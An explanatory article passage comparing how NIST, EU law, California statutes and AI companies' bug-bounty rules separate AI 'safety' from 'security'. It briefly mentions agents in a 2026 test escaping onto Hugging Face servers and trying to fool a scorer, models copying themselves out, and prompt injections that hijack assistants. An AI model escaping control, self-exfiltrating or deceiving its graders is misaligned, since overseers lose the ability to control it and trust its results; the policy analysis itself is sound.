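NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, had avoided making "safety" do all the work. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, describes a trustworthy system as:

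- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

"Safe" has a narrow meaning on this list. NIST borrows its definition from an international technical specification, in which a safe system is one that does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. The leaked conversation about depression would therefore count mainly as a privacy failure. Alignment is not on the list, though NIST's discussion of safety mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function.

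The arrangement lets an engineer report that a system is safe but insecure without contradicting herself. How reassuring that report is depends on what "under defined conditions" covers. An assistant that obeys a hostile email and orders the wrong medicine is unsafe if the conditions include such emails, but passes if they don't. People can still dispute whether safety depends on security, but whoever defines the conditions has to write down an answer.

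NIST also warns against considering the traits separately. A very secure system can still treat people unfairly, and a technique that protects privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce. Organisations have to decide which trade-offs to accept in each setting. The framework doesn't rank the traits, though it treats validity and reliability as the base for the others. That makes more sense for trustworthiness than for safety, since an unreliable system may still be harmless.

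In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues use "safety" much more broadly, to cover malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability, such as bad medical advice, and loss of control, such as an escaping agent. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and people's autonomy.

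The later edition has no separate group for privacy, although the first, in January 2025, gave it a section among the systemic risks. The report concentrates on risks that grow with the most advanced capabilities, so the omission doesn't mean that the researchers consider leaks harmless. But a minister who used its headings as a checklist might miss the 53 leaked images, which she would find by using NIST's list, because it includes privacy.

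### European law

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, defines safety much as engineers do. A consumer product is safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only minimal risks that are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for health and safety. Article 6 lists what to consider when judging a product, including the cybersecurity features needed to protect it against outside influences, such as malicious third parties, that might affect its safety.

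Under the last condition, legislators treat a security flaw as a safety flaw only where an attack could do serious harm. This is the middle version of the slogan about insecure systems. The plastic dinosaur with replaceable software would probably pass, but a connected heater that a stranger could overheat would not. The regulation is less clearly useful against a chatbot that people reach only through a website, because it governs products, not services.

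European authorities had treated a data flaw as a product danger before this clause existed. In early 2019 Iceland notified the EU's rapid alert system about the Safe-KID-One, a children's watch from the German company Enox that let parents follow a child's location. The watch's app sent unencrypted data to a server, which gave out data without checking who was asking. An intruder could read or change location histories and phone numbers, make a watch call a chosen number, speak to the child wearing it, or find the child by GPS. The alert classed the risk as serious, and the authorities ordered a recall from customers. Enox objected that a German regulator had approved the watch the year before.

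The danger, as with the woman in hiding, was that a stranger could find the child. The alert did not depend on a child having been harmed. This does not show that European product law treats all privacy violations the same way. The recall was formally based on a breach of the rules for radio equipment, and the case for it would have been much weaker if the watch had leaked only its owner's taste in music.

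The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses different scopes for different duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The official code of practice for these developers comes close to the catastrophic view by singling out four of these risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

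The Act's definition of a "serious incident", which these developers have to report, is much broader. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

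A single death that follows a chatbot's advice could therefore qualify. So could discrimination or a large leak of personal data, even if nobody is injured. The definition does not name security breaches, but the code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights or the model copying itself out of their systems.

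Elsewhere the Act separates security from safety. One article requires high-risk systems to achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but according to a recital, a component of critical infrastructure whose only purpose is cybersecurity should not count as a "safety component". Software that only protects a waterworks' pressure alarm from hackers is therefore not a safety component, though the alarm itself can be. Engineers who follow the security-informed approach might find this odd. The drafters had a practical reason, since classifying a component as a safety component can bring it under the high-risk rules.

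It is disputed whether the Act covers the break-ins of 2026. It excludes research, testing and development on AI models before companies put them on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought this exemption covered the companies' tests. Their reading has a basis in the text, because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased one that OpenAI was testing.

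The same provision excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. A company could answer that the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and that OpenAI intended a sealed test but lost control of it. If that answer is right, a company that planned a careful trial on real websites would have more duties than one whose agents reached the same websites by accident. That would be a strange result for a safety law, but it doesn't prove that the answer is wrong.

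Regulators can also point to the Act's requirement that a company notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. This suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore unreleased models altogether, but it doesn't show that every duty applies to every internal test.

Britain may avoid having to draw a line between safety and security by using a security law. In October 2026 its AI minister announced amendments to a cyber security bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the plans include reporting serious incidents and near misses, so an alignment failure would be reportable under a cybersecurity law.

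### California's threshold

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the clearest example of the narrow definition in law. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". As enacted, the law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

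The threshold of fifty people is far lower than the thousands in OpenAI's own framework. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that happens to one person at a time, such as injuries from a chatbot's medical advice.

The law requires large developers to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect their unreleased weights, so security is part of the safety framework. But unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a dangerous model, the developer would have nothing to report under that clause until somebody got hurt, perhaps a year later and in another country, and perhaps with no sign of which model was responsible. This seems backwards for a law about preventing catastrophe, because a warning is most useful while there is still time to prepare for what the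 thief might do.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much a legal threshold can exclude. The clause on loss of control also requires death or bodily injury, so it would not cover the attack, in which nobody was injured. Of the remaining clauses, the most likely to apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did try to fool a scorer, but it is debatable whether legislators had that sort of deception in mind.

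California also regulates smaller harms. SB 243, a separate law from the same autumn, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Because legislators wrote two laws with different triggers and duties, they didn't have to decide whether a suicide and a bioweapon belong under one heading.

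### What companies pay strangers to find

Bug bounty rules separate security from safety in more detail than any statute, because companies have to decide whether to pay for each report. OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws, such as those that give access to another customer's account. It excludes problems with a model's output unless they have a security effect that staff can verify. A separate safety programme accepts reports of third-party prompt injections that work reliably.

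Google started a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It pays for what a prompt injection achieves rather than for the injection itself. If hidden text makes an assistant unlock someone's front door, Google pays for a "rogue action", and if it makes the assistant send out private email, Google pays for data theft. Google lists security and abuse in a single reward table, but directs reports of jailbreaks, alignment problems and bad content to the feedback button inside the product. It reasons that staff have to study these problems across many reports, along with details of the model and the conversation, so rewards for individual finds are poorly suited to them.

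Microsoft's rules for Copilot similarly treat a prompt injection as a security vulnerability when it exposes another person's data, as EchoLeak did. They offer no reward for an injection that affects only the person who typed it, or for an answer that is merely inaccurate or offensive.

| What someone reports | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reaches data beyond their permissions | Security bounty | Security flaw | Security flaw |
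| Hidden text makes an assistant leak another person's data | Safety bounty, if the attack is reliable | Security or abuse flaw | Security flaw |
| A user jailbreaks a model in their own chat | Outside the regular programmes | Product feedback | No reward |
| A wrong or offensive answer | No reward | Product feedback | No reward |

In the second row, the same attack on the same victim is a safety problem at OpenAI and a security problem at the other two. This row is the hardest to reconcile with the view that the labels follow from the nature of the flaw. The label doesn't matter to the person whose email leaked, as long as someone fixes the flaw, but it might matter to a researcher, because the programme determines the proof required and the size of the reward.

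The companies in the last two rows mostly ask whether a flaw hurts someone other than the person who triggered it, a test that the definitions in this dispute rarely mention. The test makes sense for a security team, but it leaves out the woman who pretended to be a nurse and got a dangerous dose, because she was both the attacker and the victim. Her case still concerns the companies, but they won't pay an outsider for finding it.

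Companies pay for jailbreaks when the possible harm is large enough. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get its model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards against weapons. So a company can decline to pay for a jailbreak that produces rude language and pay well for the same technique when it produces instructions for a pathogen. The decision to pay depends on the severity of the harm, which played little part in the ordinary programmes' choice between "safety" and "security".

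OpenAI therefore uses several definitions of safety at once. Its Preparedness Framework covers only the largest harms, its safety bounty accepts reports of a single hijacked assistant, and its launch reviews consider a model's personality. These definitions are consistent with each other, as are California's two laws and the AI Act's two scopes, because deciding which dangers need the most expensive precautions is a separate task from deciding which reports to read.
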